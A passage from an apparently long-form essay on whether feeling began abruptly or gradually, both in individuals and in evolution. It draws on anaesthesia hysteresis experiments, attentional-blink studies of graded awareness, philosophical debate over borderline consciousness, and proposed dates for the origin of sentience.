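| Flies, isoflurane | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Mice unable to make noradrenaline, isoflurane | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Flies with a mutant potassium channel, isoflurane | 0.49 | 0.47 |

A mouse breathing 0.4 per cent halothane may therefore be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which state it was in before. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Agar also shows it, melting at 85°C but not setting again until it cools to 40°C. So does the model circuit that jumps into activity and stays active when its input falls back.

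Two findings count against the idea that the gap arises simply because the drug takes time to leave the brain. Friedman and colleagues measured the drug in the brains of mice and found less of it at the midpoint for waking than at the midpoint for going under. Also, mutant mice that cannot make noradrenaline, a signalling chemical that promotes wakefulness, had a much wider gap than their siblings. Restoring noradrenaline in the brain alone raised the concentration at which they woke to 0.79 per cent, close to normal.

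Hysteresis is what one would expect if the brain had two stable states, but the group results don't show how abruptly any one animal changes. The standard curve for such results gives the share of animals still responding at concentration *c* as

share = 1 / (1 + (*c*/*c*₅₀)ⁿ)

where *c*₅₀ is the midpoint and *n* sets the steepness. For mice breathing halothane, *n* was 30.9 on the way under and 3.7 on the way back. So the share under anaesthesia rose from 10 to 90 per cent between concentrations of about 0.72 and 0.83 per cent, while the share awake needed a fall from 0.49 to 0.15 per cent to rise as far. A shallow curve like the one for waking could come from mice that each woke slowly, or from mice that each woke in an instant but at different concentrations.

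McKinstry-Wu, Wasilczuk and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of stochastic fluctuations in responsiveness*, therefore followed individual animals. They kept 20 mice at 0.6 per cent isoflurane and, after two hours, began testing every three minutes whether each mouse would turn over. On average, 44 per cent did so in each test, but every mouse succeeded in some tests and failed in others, although the dose never changed. A mouse that had just failed was more likely to fail the next test than one that had just succeeded. Seventy-two zebrafish larvae showed the same pattern on a different anaesthetic, propofol.

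A mouse can only pass or fail this test, so the all-or-nothing results do not show that a brain near the threshold flips between two states. A mouse whose arousal drifted slowly up and down across the level it needed to turn over would also have runs of successes and runs of failures. *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* adds a measure that does not depend on turning over. At the same dose of isoflurane, a mouse's brain activity differed according to whether it had previously been awake or deeply anaesthetised, and the difference faded with time. The mouse's history therefore affects its brain activity as well as its behaviour, but a fading difference is not evidence of a sudden switch.

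The human evidence is less clear. Nobody can measure the concentration of an anaesthetic in a patient's brain as directly as in a mouse's, so an apparent gap between the concentrations at which patients go under and wake may only reflect the drug's delay in moving between blood and brain. *The Inert Brain* (Luppi, Spindler and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of propofol that disagree on whether the gap exists. It suggests that the gap seen in animals comes from the grogginess that also follows ordinary sleep, because a drowsy brain needs less anaesthetic to stay under. Grogginess could explain hysteresis without a sudden jump into consciousness, though it does not rule one out.

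Kim, Moon and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of hysteresis in human brain networks*, found hysteresis in electrical recordings from 22 volunteers. The pattern of synchrony between parts of the brain changed along one path as the volunteers lost the ability to squeeze a hand on command, and returned along another as they regained it. The team also built a model of 78 connected brain regions, in which feedback could make synchrony appear or collapse suddenly. The case for a sudden jump rests mainly on this model, because the analysis of the volunteers compared selected stretches of recording from before, during and after unconsciousness.

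*Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia* (Sanders and Maze, 2013) distinguishes being unresponsive from being unconscious, and both from being cut off from one's surroundings. Someone who cannot squeeze a hand might be dreaming, for example. So even if responsiveness switches abruptly, feeling may come and go at other times or more slowly.

### Noticing a word

People can at least report what they see. In an attentional blink experiment, they watch a rapid stream of items for two targets and often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first. *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (Sergent and Dehaene, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants rated the visibility of the second target, a word, on a continuous scale. They mostly used the ends of the scale, and they either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

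Sergent and Dehaene attribute this to a bifurcation in brain activity, in which a signal either dies away or sustains itself by reverberating. Brain recordings fit this explanation fairly well. Dehaene (2026) presents recordings in which the responses to seen and unseen words are identical at 96 and 180 milliseconds, then diverge suddenly at about 270 milliseconds. The later waves are either present or absent.

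The brain responds to a faint sound in one of two ways even when the listener does not have to report anything. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tested this by playing faint sounds to people who had no task. The same sound produced sustained brain activity about 250 to 300 milliseconds later on some occasions and not on others.

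Other experiments suggest that awareness comes in degrees. Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, replied to Sergent and Dehaene with evidence that the way people report their experience affects the result. Many later studies have used a scale with four described levels, from no experience through a brief glimpse to a clear experience, and people often choose the middle levels. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists several such findings, including a follow-up in which people reported intermediate visibility for words during the attentional blink. Sergent and Dehaene themselves found intermediate ratings when they masked words with other images. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* describes tests on 112 adults using four methods, including the attentional blink. A model with a single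 continuous scale accounted for all the results.

Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, showed people a faint scene for a tenth of a second while they searched for a letter. The average clarity rating rose from 10 to 90 per cent of its range over about 8 percentage points of contrast when the search was easy, and over about 13 when it was hard. Kumar and Srinivasan conclude that awareness becomes more graded when attention is scarce. But averages can mislead here, as they can with mice. The average would also rise more slowly if each scene were either clear or invisible and the threshold varied more from trial to trial during the hard search.

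Some of the conflict may come from differences between tasks. *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink* (Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2022) found both gradual and all-or-none awareness within the blink, depending on the task. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) proposes that simple features such as colour become visible gradually, whereas meaning tends to arrive all at once. Another proposal is that each feature is either conscious or not, but features become conscious separately. Someone might see that a word is long and red without being able to read it, and so reasonably give it a middling rating.

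No rating scale can settle whether awareness of an image can be partial. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that a person who reports a "brief glimpse" might be partly aware of an image or fully aware of a poor one. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* favours the second reading, in which awareness is full and only the amount of content varies. (Bayne, Hohwy and Owen have separately questioned whether consciousness as a whole has levels.) Either way, a brief glimpse is definitely an experience, as a faint itch is.

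The dispute also affects the evidence from babies. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* notes that researchers looking for signs of consciousness in infants have assumed that it is all-or-none, and suggests that graded brain signals may be better markers. If so, a baby might have experiences well before its brain produces the late wave that researchers look for.

Perception is also the least suitable of these cases for studying how feeling begins, because a participant who misses a word is conscious throughout. Seeing the next word adds one experience to others the participant is already having, whereas an unfeeling ancestor had no experiences at all.

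### From one life to a lineage

Even if further research showed that feeling switches on abruptly in every fetus and every patient, it would not follow that feeling began abruptly in evolution. A developing brain follows a genetic programme that selection has refined in ancestors that already felt, so its parts can form in advance and then start working at the same time. Similarly, the human heart begins to beat about three weeks after conception, but this does not imply that hearts evolved in one step.

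Development also doesn't indicate how large the evolutionary step was. A fetus that feels nothing in one week and something a few weeks later has had the same genes throughout. If development were a guide to evolution, the genetic difference between an unfeeling species and a feeling one could be zero. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* follows the biologist Niko Tinbergen in treating a trait's development in an individual and its evolution as separate questions, each with its own evidence.

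An abrupt change in each individual is also compatible with a very slow change across generations. For example, the members of a lineage might always wake within a tenth of a second. In the earliest generations, waking would start activity that involves no feeling. Over a million years, that activity could change until waking brought on a state that was neither clearly felt nor clearly unfelt, and much later a definite feeling. Conversely, a single mutation might produce the first animal able to feel, even if feeling developed in that animal over several weeks of growth.

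Anaesthesia does support part of the small-step hypothesis. If it can remove all feeling, then the same wiring can exist with or without feeling, and a change in the brain's chemistry is enough to switch between the two. An unfeeling ancestor could in principle have had similar wiring and needed only some change in chemistry or circumstances to begin feeling. But, as in the experiments on genes and cells, the patient's brain could already feel. The ancestor's wiring would have had to evolve in animals that had never felt anything.

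The flies weaken the argument from abruptness further. They show the same hysteresis as mice, but experts disagree about whether they feel. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 48 per cent of respondents thought that at least some flies are conscious. If no flies are conscious, then a nervous system can have a barrier between an active and an inactive state without feeling anything in either state. Such a barrier may have existed long before feeling did, and a feeling animal that inherited it could wake abruptly no matter how slowly feeling had evolved.

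## Can a creature be a borderline case of feeling?

If a lineage's waking brain activity slowly changed from unfelt to felt, some states along the way would have to be neither clearly felt nor clearly unfelt. Many philosophers think such states are impossible, however slowly brains evolve.

William James discussed an early version of the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). In the evolutionary story as he tells it, nothing new ever enters the world. The atoms that once drifted in a nebula now make up our brains, and the brain's history is how they came to be packed together that way. But consciousness doesn't look like a way of packing atoms. Some evolutionists tried to make its arrival seem less abrupt by calling the first consciousness "nascent". James thought this was a quibble, because "discontinuity comes in if a new nature comes in at all", however small it is. He compared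 it to the excuse of a young woman in the novel *Mr Midshipman Easy*, who says of her illegitimate baby that it was a very small one.

James was right that calling the first feeling faint doesn't explain how it arose. It is as hard to see how unfeeling matter could produce a slight tingle as how it could produce a toothache. But "nascent" means "being born", and birth takes time. Halfway through a delivery, there may be no definite answer to whether the baby has been born yet, whatever its size. The first consciousness could likewise have been a borderline case rather than a small one, and the joke about the baby doesn't rule that out. James also assumes that feeling is a new nature added to the old materials, which materialists deny.

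James concluded that if evolution is to be continuous all the way, some consciousness must have existed from the beginning, an atom of it for every atom of the nebula. He did not accept this "mind-dust" himself. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, quotes the passage and also rejects mind-dust, as ad hoc and possibly incoherent. He nevertheless agrees that feeling is all or none, a 0/1 phenomenon, so he has to accept that it began suddenly, which he thinks no causal explanation can account for.

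### A chain of parents

Picture a dog, her mother, her mother's mother and so on, back to a single-celled organism. The line contains at least hundreds of millions of creatures, and each is almost identical to its parent. Four claims about it all look reasonable:

1. The first organism definitely could not feel.
2. The dog definitely can.
3. Every creature in the line either definitely can feel or definitely cannot.
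4. No creature that definitely can feel had a parent that definitely could not.

They cannot all be true. The dog can feel, so by the fourth claim her mother was not a creature that definitely couldn't feel. By the third claim, her mother therefore definitely could. Repeating this reasoning for her grandmother and each earlier ancestor leads to the conclusion that the single cell could feel, which contradicts the first claim. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time raises the same problem.

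Schwitzgebel sets out four options for living creatures, each of which means giving up one claim. Either everything is conscious, or nothing is, or there is a sharp line, or consciousness is a vague property with borderline cases. He argues that anyone who picks one of the first two must still choose between the other two. A panpsychist who grants experience to a single electron must still say which groups of particles have experiences as a group. If every group does, each particle in your body belongs to a separate conscious subject for every way of grouping it with other particles in the observable universe. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ particles, so the number of subjects would have more than 10⁷⁹ digits. A panpsychist who finds this excessive needs a boundary between groups that are subjects and groups that aren't, and that boundary is either sharp or vague.

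People who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists are in a similar position. They usually accept that a person looking at a sunset has some real psychological property that a stone lacks, and we can ask whether that property has borderline cases. (Grilo, who thinks the line is a convention, in effect gives up the third claim until someone sets one.) Most of the dispute is therefore about whether to reject the third claim or the fourth.

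### What it would mean for the boundary to be vague

Giving up the third claim means treating "can feel" as vague, like "bald". On one standard account, a word is vague if people could make it precise in many equally acceptable ways. Suppose that any cut-off between 10,000 and 20,000 hairs would be acceptable for "bald". A man with 5,000 hairs is definitely bald, because he is bald on every acceptable cut-off, and a man with 50,000 definitely isn't. A man with 14,000 is a borderline case, because he is bald on some acceptable cut-offs and not on others.

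Suppose that the acceptable cut-offs for "can feel" are spread over ten million generations of the dog's ancestors. Each cut-off falls between some parent and its offspring, so it is true that somewhere in the line a creature that could feel had a parent that couldn't. But no single pair is separated by every acceptable cut-off, so there is no pair of which this is definitely true. On this account there was a first animal that could feel, but there is no fact about which animal it was. Odd as this sounds, we say the same sort of thing about a man who went bald in his forties, that he became bald at some point but there is no fact about exactly when.

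The ten million generations of borderline cases seem to need a first and a last member. But if one particular animal were the first borderline case, there would again be a sharp line, this time between a parent that definitely couldn't feel and its borderline offspring. Defenders of vagueness usually answer that "borderline" is vague too. Philosophers disagree about how to make that answer work, but the same difficulty arises for "bald", so it gives no special reason to think that feeling has a sharp boundary.

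Some philosophers conclude that all these words have sharp boundaries. These epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that one particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not, and that we cannot find out which. Schwitzgebel points out, however, that we could know a case to be borderline. If scientists had the right theory of consciousness, they could say which amounts of information-sharing in a brain were definitely enough and which definitely weren't, and the animals in between would be the borderline cases. Biologists would hesitate over earthworms if the worms were borderline cases, but also if they were definite cases that biologists couldn't identify, so their hesitation isn't evidence for either side.

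Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists can still take part in the dispute by asking whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose boundary nobody can find or cares much about, or more like an electron being in its lowest orbital.

The main reason for thinking it is like "green" is that most theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. Some tie it to flexible learning, which can be more or less flexible, and others to holding a memory across a gap between two events, which can be longer or shorter. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, gives a tighter version of the argument, using Francis Crick and Christof Koch's old proposal that consciousness is a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the brain's neurons. Nobody thinks the rhythm must be exactly 40 rather than 40.0001. Consciousness can't be identical with each of these exact rhythms,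 because they differ from one another, and nothing singles one of them out. It could only be identical with a rhythm of *roughly* 40 cycles, and some rhythms are borderline cases of that.

This works only where no value is a more natural boundary than any other. Integrated information theory and the model of neurons that excite one another both have exact thresholds, so a physical theory of feeling could in principle supply a sharp boundary and a reason for it. Most of the theories that neuroscientists favour don't supply such a boundary.

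Even if feeling doesn't come in degrees, there may be no answer to when it began, because "conscious" may not pick out a single property. David Papineau, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, compares the word to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked the same, nothing in the earlier use of the Inuit word settled whether it applied to the new product. Similarly, several properties may occur together in every conscious human, and nothing in our use of "conscious" may select one of them. Suppose one of these properties appeared in our ancestors 560 million years ago and another 40 million years later, each in a single generation. Both onsets would be sharp, but there would be no fact about which was the onset of consciousness. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is so unspecific. He thinks it refers to an obvious property that a pain, a visual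 sensation and a conscious thought all share.

### Can anyone conceive of a state in between?

Tye accepts that the physical candidates are vague, but he denies that consciousness is. He challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a borderline case, and argues that the usual attempts fail. In one example, a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked, and the patient can't say whether the feeling is pain or only pressure. The patient definitely feels something, although it is unclear what.

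A harder case is a person listening through headphones for very faint sounds, who sometimes can't tell whether there was one. Tye answers that someone who hears no sound hears silence, and that hearing silence is an experience. He cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2023), which found that people judge one long sound to last longer than two short sounds of the same total length, and make the same mistake about silences in a noisy background. This is decent evidence that people hear silences and don't merely fail to hear sounds. But these listeners were conscious throughout. A creature with no experiences doesn't hear silence, so the experiment leaves open whether anything lies between hearing silence and experiencing nothing.

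Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light at all. He allows that consciousness varies in intensity but denies that the statement "this creature is conscious" can be partly true. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen (2016) similarly compare having a subjective point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't, and contrast it with being healthy.

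Godfrey-Smith replies that consciousness may vary along many dimensions, as the complexity of organisms does, without any single ranking from least to most. Bayne and his colleagues could accept that, since members of the United Nations also differ in many ways. Godfrey-Smith also gives a better reply, that a point of view can itself become more or less definite. Even membership of the United Nations has not always been clear-cut. After Yugoslavia broke up, Serbia and Montenegro claimed its seat. In 1992 the General Assembly barred them from its work without formally ending Yugoslavia's membership. Until they joined as a new member in 2000, lawyers disagreed about whether they already belonged.

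Comparisons with lights and memberships don't prove much, and two philosophers have tried to give stronger arguments. Michael Antony argued in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that our concept of a conscious state fails some of the conditions for conceiving of borderline cases. To understand that baldness is vague, one has to be able to picture a series of people with less and less hair. Antony finds nothing that corresponds to hair in the case of consciousness. Felt qualities and having a point of view don't work, because any amount of either already implies consciousness. Physical features, such as connections between neurons, aren't part of the concept, because people who disagree about whether the mind is physical still share the concept.

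Simon argues that whenever something is a borderline case of a vague word, some description of it would show a fully competent speaker why. Among ordinary European men, for example, "five feet ten inches" shows why someone is a borderline case of "tall". Simon then turns to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but experience nothing. If zombies are conceivable, any purely physical description of a creature leaves open that it definitely has no experience, so no such description can show that the creature is a borderline case. This would apply to a signal on the verge of spreading through the brain, to a patient with a damaged cortex, and to a slug.

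Simon doesn't think descriptions of experience help either. The phrase "gradually falling asleep" could describe a passage through borderline states, but it fits equally well if experience stops at an exact moment that the sleeper doesn't notice. If there are no descriptions of the right kind, there are no borderline cases.

Simon allows that competent speakers can overlook what makes a case borderline. If "water" refers to a particular chemical, a mixture of three-quarters water and one-quarter of some lookalike may be a borderline case of water, even though many people who use the word competently would miss it. Simon denies that the same can be said of a brain signal that has spread halfway, because the meaning of "water" together with the chemistry settles what the mixture is, while nothing in the meaning of "conscious" ties it to physics in that way. His conclusion therefore depends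 on this difference. As an exception, he allows that if matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe, and we one day formed concepts of it, those concepts might reveal borderline cases that nobody can describe now.

### Trying to imagine the unimaginable

Schwitzgebel grants that borderline consciousness is impossible to imagine in the way people want to. To imagine a snail's experience is to imagine what it is like to be the snail. If the snail is a borderline case, it isn't definitely like anything to be the snail, so any experience we imagine will misrepresent it. He compares this to looking through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. Nobody borderline bald will appear, but that is no reason to think such people don't exist.

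The same goes for memory, since a sleeper who passed through a borderline state on waking would have no definite experience to recall. According to a review of Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we imagine a conscious state from the inside by putting ourselves into one that resembles it, so a successful attempt to imagine a borderline state would itself be only borderline conscious. The reviewer credits Geoffrey Hall (2022) with a detailed account of how vagueness in consciousness could make our knowledge of it vague in this way. If it is indeterminate whether a state was felt, it may also be indeterminate whether anyone knows what it was like, and then nobody could have the clear example that Tye asks for.

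An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first. No one will be able to imagine a borderline case if consciousness is sharp, but if Schwitzgebel and Hall are right, no one will be able to if it is vague either. Someone who began by thinking a sharp line three times as likely as a vague one should therefore still think so after trying and failing to imagine a half-felt pain. The failure also doesn't support vagueness. Schwitzgebel's case for vagueness relies on the graded theories and on his objections to the other three options.

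Tye thinks the case against borderline consciousness rests on more than our failure to imagine it. He thinks we know by reflection alone that consciousness has no borderline cases, just as we know that nothing can be red and green all over at once. Schwitzgebel answers that people are often wrong about which of their concepts have sharp boundaries. In 1500 many might have thought that metals ranged continuously from lead to gold, and that everything was either alive or not. Scientists later found that gold is an element with an exact definition and that life has borderline cases.

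Godfrey-Smith also compares experience to life. Viruses reproduce but have no metabolism of their own, and biologists found it more useful to describe which features of living things they have than to keep asking whether they are alive. He expects something similar to happen with experience, which he thinks may turn out to be a cluster of features, each with its own history. He is particularly suspicious of intuitions about what experience could be like, because we know our own minds from the inside and everything else from the outside, and if materialism is true, this difference is bound to mislead us. Phrases such as "the lights are on" and "something it is like" add to the problem because they suggest, before anyone has argued for it, that a creature either has experience or doesn't.

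Tye reasonably answers that to be alive is to do enough of certain things, such as growing, reproducing and using energy, so something could always have done only some of them. He thinks consciousness has no such definition, and that if people began using the word for some set of functions, they would be talking about something else. The review replies that a nineteenth-century believer in a vital force could have said the same about life, and that our certainty about consciousness may likewise come from thinking of it as an extra ingredient.

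I find the comparison with life less decisive than either Godfrey-Smith or the review does. Once biologists had explained how organisms grow, feed and reproduce, very few people thought that life itself was still unexplained. But many people think feeling would remain unexplained even if we knew everything about how a brain works. If they are wrong, the comparison is a good one, but it won't convince them that they are wrong.

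The inconceivability objection recurs in related disputes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson had to answer it in their argument about counting subjects. They were partly inspired by Daniel Dennett, who held that a brain contains many drafts of its story about the world at once, all at different stages of editing.

### If consciousness was always there

Tye solves the problem by giving up the first claim about the dog's ancestors. He thinks consciousness can't be physical, because it is sharp and every physical candidate for it is vague. If it arose during evolution, something sharp, new and non-physical must have appeared when certain vaguely defined things began to happen in brains, which Tye finds very hard to believe. He concludes that it never arose, and that some consciousness has always belonged to the smallest constituents of matter.

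According to the review, Tye calls this basic element consciousness* in the 2021 book. It has no content, so an electron doesn't see, hear or want anything. Rocks and trees, as wholes, don't have experiences either. Particles pass their consciousness* on to a larger system only when they make up representations that are ready to guide its actions and thoughts. Tye compares this with a play in which each act is elegant. Whether the whole play is elegant depends on how the acts fit together. On this view, evolution produced the representations and so determined what animals were conscious of, but it didn't have to produce consciousness itself.

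This answers James's demand for continuity better than a "nascent" consciousness does. But the dog's ancestors raise the same problem again. At some point in the line, particles began to pass their consciousness* on to a whole animal, and Tye admits that it can be vague whether an animal's representations are ready to guide action. If the passing-on is nevertheless sharp, as it is on the review's reading, then one of two almost identical borderline animals has experiences and the other has none, for no evident reason. Tye rejected physical theories for drawing this kind of arbitrary line. Schwitzgebel reads him as allowing that it may be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. In that case, the basic element has not removed borderline cases of consciousness, which Tye said nobody could conceive of.

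James had already found another difficulty with building minds out of mental atoms. He argued that if bits of feeling could join up by themselves, cutting the nerves between two parts of a brain shouldn't divide a mind, because the bits could still fuse across the cut. Tye can say that the cut matters because it destroys the representations. But then whether there is a subject depends on the physical arrangement, as it does for a materialist, and consciousness* adds a new fundamental property to nature without making the boundary any easier to draw. Schwitzgebel considers it an advantage of his own view that it doesn't include consciousness*.

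Even if Tye is right, sentience had a beginning. Consciousness without content is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so the first experience that was bad for anyone came later, with animals.

### Neither good nor bad

Tye's dental patient can be in a state that is neither definitely pain nor definitely not, and Simon agrees that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. Neither thinks this makes consciousness vague, since the person is definitely feeling something. But sentience also requires that something feel good or bad.

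Tye also describes a hospital patient who slowly turns up a supply of morphine until pain gives way to pleasure. The experiences in between are hard to classify as either. If an ancestor of the dog had only experiences like those, it would have been definitely conscious but a borderline case of sentience. Someone who finds a half-felt state absurd could therefore accept that sentience began gradually, provided neutral experience came first. If the first experience was already a definite discomfort, whether sentience had borderline cases depends on whether consciousness did.

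The answer also depends on what valence is like. In Robinson and Berridge's model of the salt-deprived rats, the value of the lever is a number that passes through zero, and a number is either below zero or not. If pleasantness worked like that, one of the patient's experiences might be exactly neutral, and an experience even slightly less pleasant would be bad. But the model describes what attracts a rat, and nobody has shown that pleasantness has an exact zero. Most people who have held their hands under cold water a little too long on a hot day would find it hard to say when it stopped being pleasant.

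## When did feeling begin, and how suddenly?

The onset of feeling might have a rough date even if there is no fact about exactly when it happened, just as a man can go bald in his forties without there being an exact moment when he became bald. Researchers have proposed dates ranging from the first cells, about 3.5 billion years ago, to early mammals, about 200 million years ago. Several fall in the Cambrian, but they are based on different traits, and some are dates of different things.

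### Feeling in every cell

The psychologist Arthur Reber gives the earliest date. He thinks all cells feel, so feeling is as old as life and feeling animals did not evolve from unfeeling ones.

Single cells do more than one might expect. In *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025), the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg describes how the bacterium *E. coli* detects nutrients, toxins, acidity, oxygen, light and temperature, and swims with five to ten rotating filaments. When conditions are good, the filaments turn counterclockwise and drive the cell forward. When conditions get worse, the motors reverse and the filaments pull in different directions. The cell then tumbles and heads off on a new course, and in this way it ends up in better places without ever choosing a direction.

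Feinberg concludes that the bacterium senses but does not feel, partly because hard-wired molecular systems fully explain what it does. That proves little, because if the mind is wholly physical, a complete account of a rat's neurons would also explain what the rat does, even if the rat feels. His other reason, that a bacterium has nothing like the brain structures that support feeling in animals, is more persuasive, but Reber would deny that feeling needs such structures.

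Godfrey-Smith takes a middle position. All known cells have what biologists call minimal cognition, which means they sense their surroundings, respond in ways that matter to their survival and perhaps keep some trace of the past. He thinks this gives a cell a thin sort of point of view, which is part, but not all, of what makes up experience.

If Reber is right, feeling began when life did. Even then, it need not have had a sharp beginning, because the first self-maintaining chemical systems may have been neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless.

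### From nerve nets to brains

Animals had to solve the cell's problems again on a much larger scale, with many cells acting as one body. In Godfrey-Smith's account, experience arose from how nervous systems did this. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets spread through its body, each with its own job. Jellyfish that swim actively behave in a more unified way. In worms, insects and vertebrates, the animal's current behaviour is accompanied by patterns of activity across much of the brain, including areas usually classed as sensory. A sight, a touch or a change inside the body can alter such a pattern at many points at once.

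Biologists have found these brain-wide patterns in animals whose last common ancestor lived before the Cambrian, so the patterns may be that old, unless they evolved more than once. During the Cambrian, eyes and other long-range senses became more important, and animals relied more on the circuits that discount their own movements. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gave animals a much firmer point of view, with brain activity that combined many influences at each moment. He compares this to a driver's experience, which may include the road, the hardness of the seat, a mood and some hunger all at once.

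He finds it hard not to think of such an animal as having experiences, though he admits that this intuition doesn't count for much. He describes much of the history as an account of how experience could have arisen, and he gives no single date for its origin. In his view, several features with separate histories came together, and some animals had only a few of them. Because he leaves pleasure and pain aside, he also doesn't say when anything first felt bad.

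Feinberg divides a similar history into three stages. Single cells that sense but do not feel appeared 3.5 to 3.4 billion years ago. "Presentient" animals, with simple nervous systems, appeared about 570 million years ago, and sentient ones between 560 and 520 million years ago. He counts vertebrates, arthropods, velvet worms and cephalopods such as the octopus as sentient. (He too uses the word for felt experience of any kind.)

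Feinberg's example of a presentient animal is amphioxus, a fish-shaped creature about five centimetres long that resembles the ancestors of vertebrates. Its brain may have more than 20,000 neurons, and touching its front end makes it flee. But its single frontal eye is probably too simple to form an image, and it lacks the circuits that Feinberg thinks good and bad feelings need. Sentient animals have many more neurons, more specialised ones, more levels of processing and more communication between the levels. He relies on these features because a system can have properties that its parts lack, and he expects systems with more interacting levels to have more such properties.

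That is a reason to expect complex brains to do new things, but not yet a reason to expect feeling to be among them, or to expect it at this level of complexity rather than a lower or higher one. Neuron counts don't give a clear threshold either. Feinberg says that brains at the sentient stage have more than about 100,000 neurons, and he places all arthropods at that stage. Yet the wasp *Megaphragma*, an arthropod, has only about 7,400, fewer than amphioxus.

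Feinberg calls the emergence of sentience "punctuated", which suggests jumps, but he adds that the transitions are very broad in evolutionary time. By his dates, the transition from presentient to sentient animals took between 10 and 50 million years. He places presentient animals "somewhere between" sensing and sentience, which could mean they were borderline cases of feeling, or that they felt nothing but had some of the necessary machinery.

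### Learning without limit

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look at what an animal can learn. Nearly every animal with a brain can learn something, and so can some without one, so they need a more demanding kind of learning. They call it unlimited associative learning. The account they wrote with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020), gives it five components:

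1. The animal can learn about a compound of features, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes and has a certain smell.
2. The thing can be new to it, with no inborn reaction and no earlier reward or punishment attached.
3. What it has learned can be the basis for learning more. If the buzzing thing means a sting, a bush where such things gather can come to mean danger.
4. It can connect two events with a gap between them, even when the first is over before the second begins.
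5. It can quickly change the value it gives to something, for example when a food that was good becomes harmful.

"Unlimited" means only that no animal could live long enough to form every association it is capable of forming. Suppose an animal can distinguish 20 features, each of which an object may have or lack. That makes about a million possible objects, and learning about one a minute, day and night, would take two years. With 40 features, it would take two million years.

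To connect this with consciousness, Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed a method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most accept that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. Gánti looked for one property that requires all of these and chose the ability to pass an open-ended range of variations to offspring.

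Their list for consciousness has eight items. A conscious animal combines features into objects, attends to some things and ignores others, represents the world and its own body, and holds information together over time. It also evaluates things as good or bad, acts as an embodied agent, distinguishes itself from everything else, and makes information from each of its systems available to the others. Birch and colleagues argue that unlimited associative learning needs all eight. For example, an animal can't learn about a compound stimulus unless it can combine its features and pick them out from the background, and it can't learn from its own actions if it confuses their effects with outside events.

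They don't claim that any item on the list is necessary for feeling. They made the list demanding so that researchers with different theories could agree that an animal with all eight is conscious. They therefore treat the learning as a sign that the transition "has gone to completion", not as its first moment, and use it to give a date by which consciousness had already evolved. An animal with five of the eight might feel too, and Birch and colleagues expect "grey areas" of this kind unless the capacity appeared all at once. *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* objects that without a theory of the mechanism, the framework can't be used to judge such cases.

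Using a simpler kind of learning as the sign of feeling would give an earlier date, but a less reliable one. Birch points out in a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book that people can learn a surprising amount from things they don't consciously perceive. For example, they can come to fear an image shown too briefly for them to see.

Ginsburg and Jablonka infer from published experiments that most vertebrates have the full ability, as do some arthropods and the coleoids (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Researchers have found several of the components in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but as of 2020 Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested the components together. Honeybees learn compound patterns by sight and build one association on another by smell, so two separate and more limited abilities might explain the results. A pond snail can also build one association on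 another, at least with simple tastes, so the ability may turn out to be more widespread.

If the inferences hold, consciousness probably evolved at least three times, since the common ancestors of these groups had much simpler nervous systems. In vertebrates, it would have evolved no later than the Cambrian. In coleoids, it could have evolved much later, because they split from the ancestors of the nautilus only about 400 million years ago.

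Ginsburg and Jablonka have sometimes gone beyond the cautious reading. They and Bronfman argued in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016) that sentience "first emerged" as selection favoured this kind of learning in the Cambrian. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, compare the world before sentience to a forest in which a falling tree makes no sound. They also suggest that the first conscious animals suffered most, because they learned to fear too many things and had not yet evolved good ways to forget.

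A list of sufficient conditions can't support these claims about the beginning of feeling without the further premise that feeling requires every condition on the list. Jablonka and Ginsburg do think that experience consists of the processes behind this learning working together, but that is their theory of consciousness, and the dates of the learning can't establish it. The "no later than" date can also be wrong if the list isn't sufficient. *Designing Brains for Pain* objects that nobody has shown that such learning requires feeling, and cites octopuses that learned to avoid a red ball with what may be a simple one-way circuit.

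### A currency for choices

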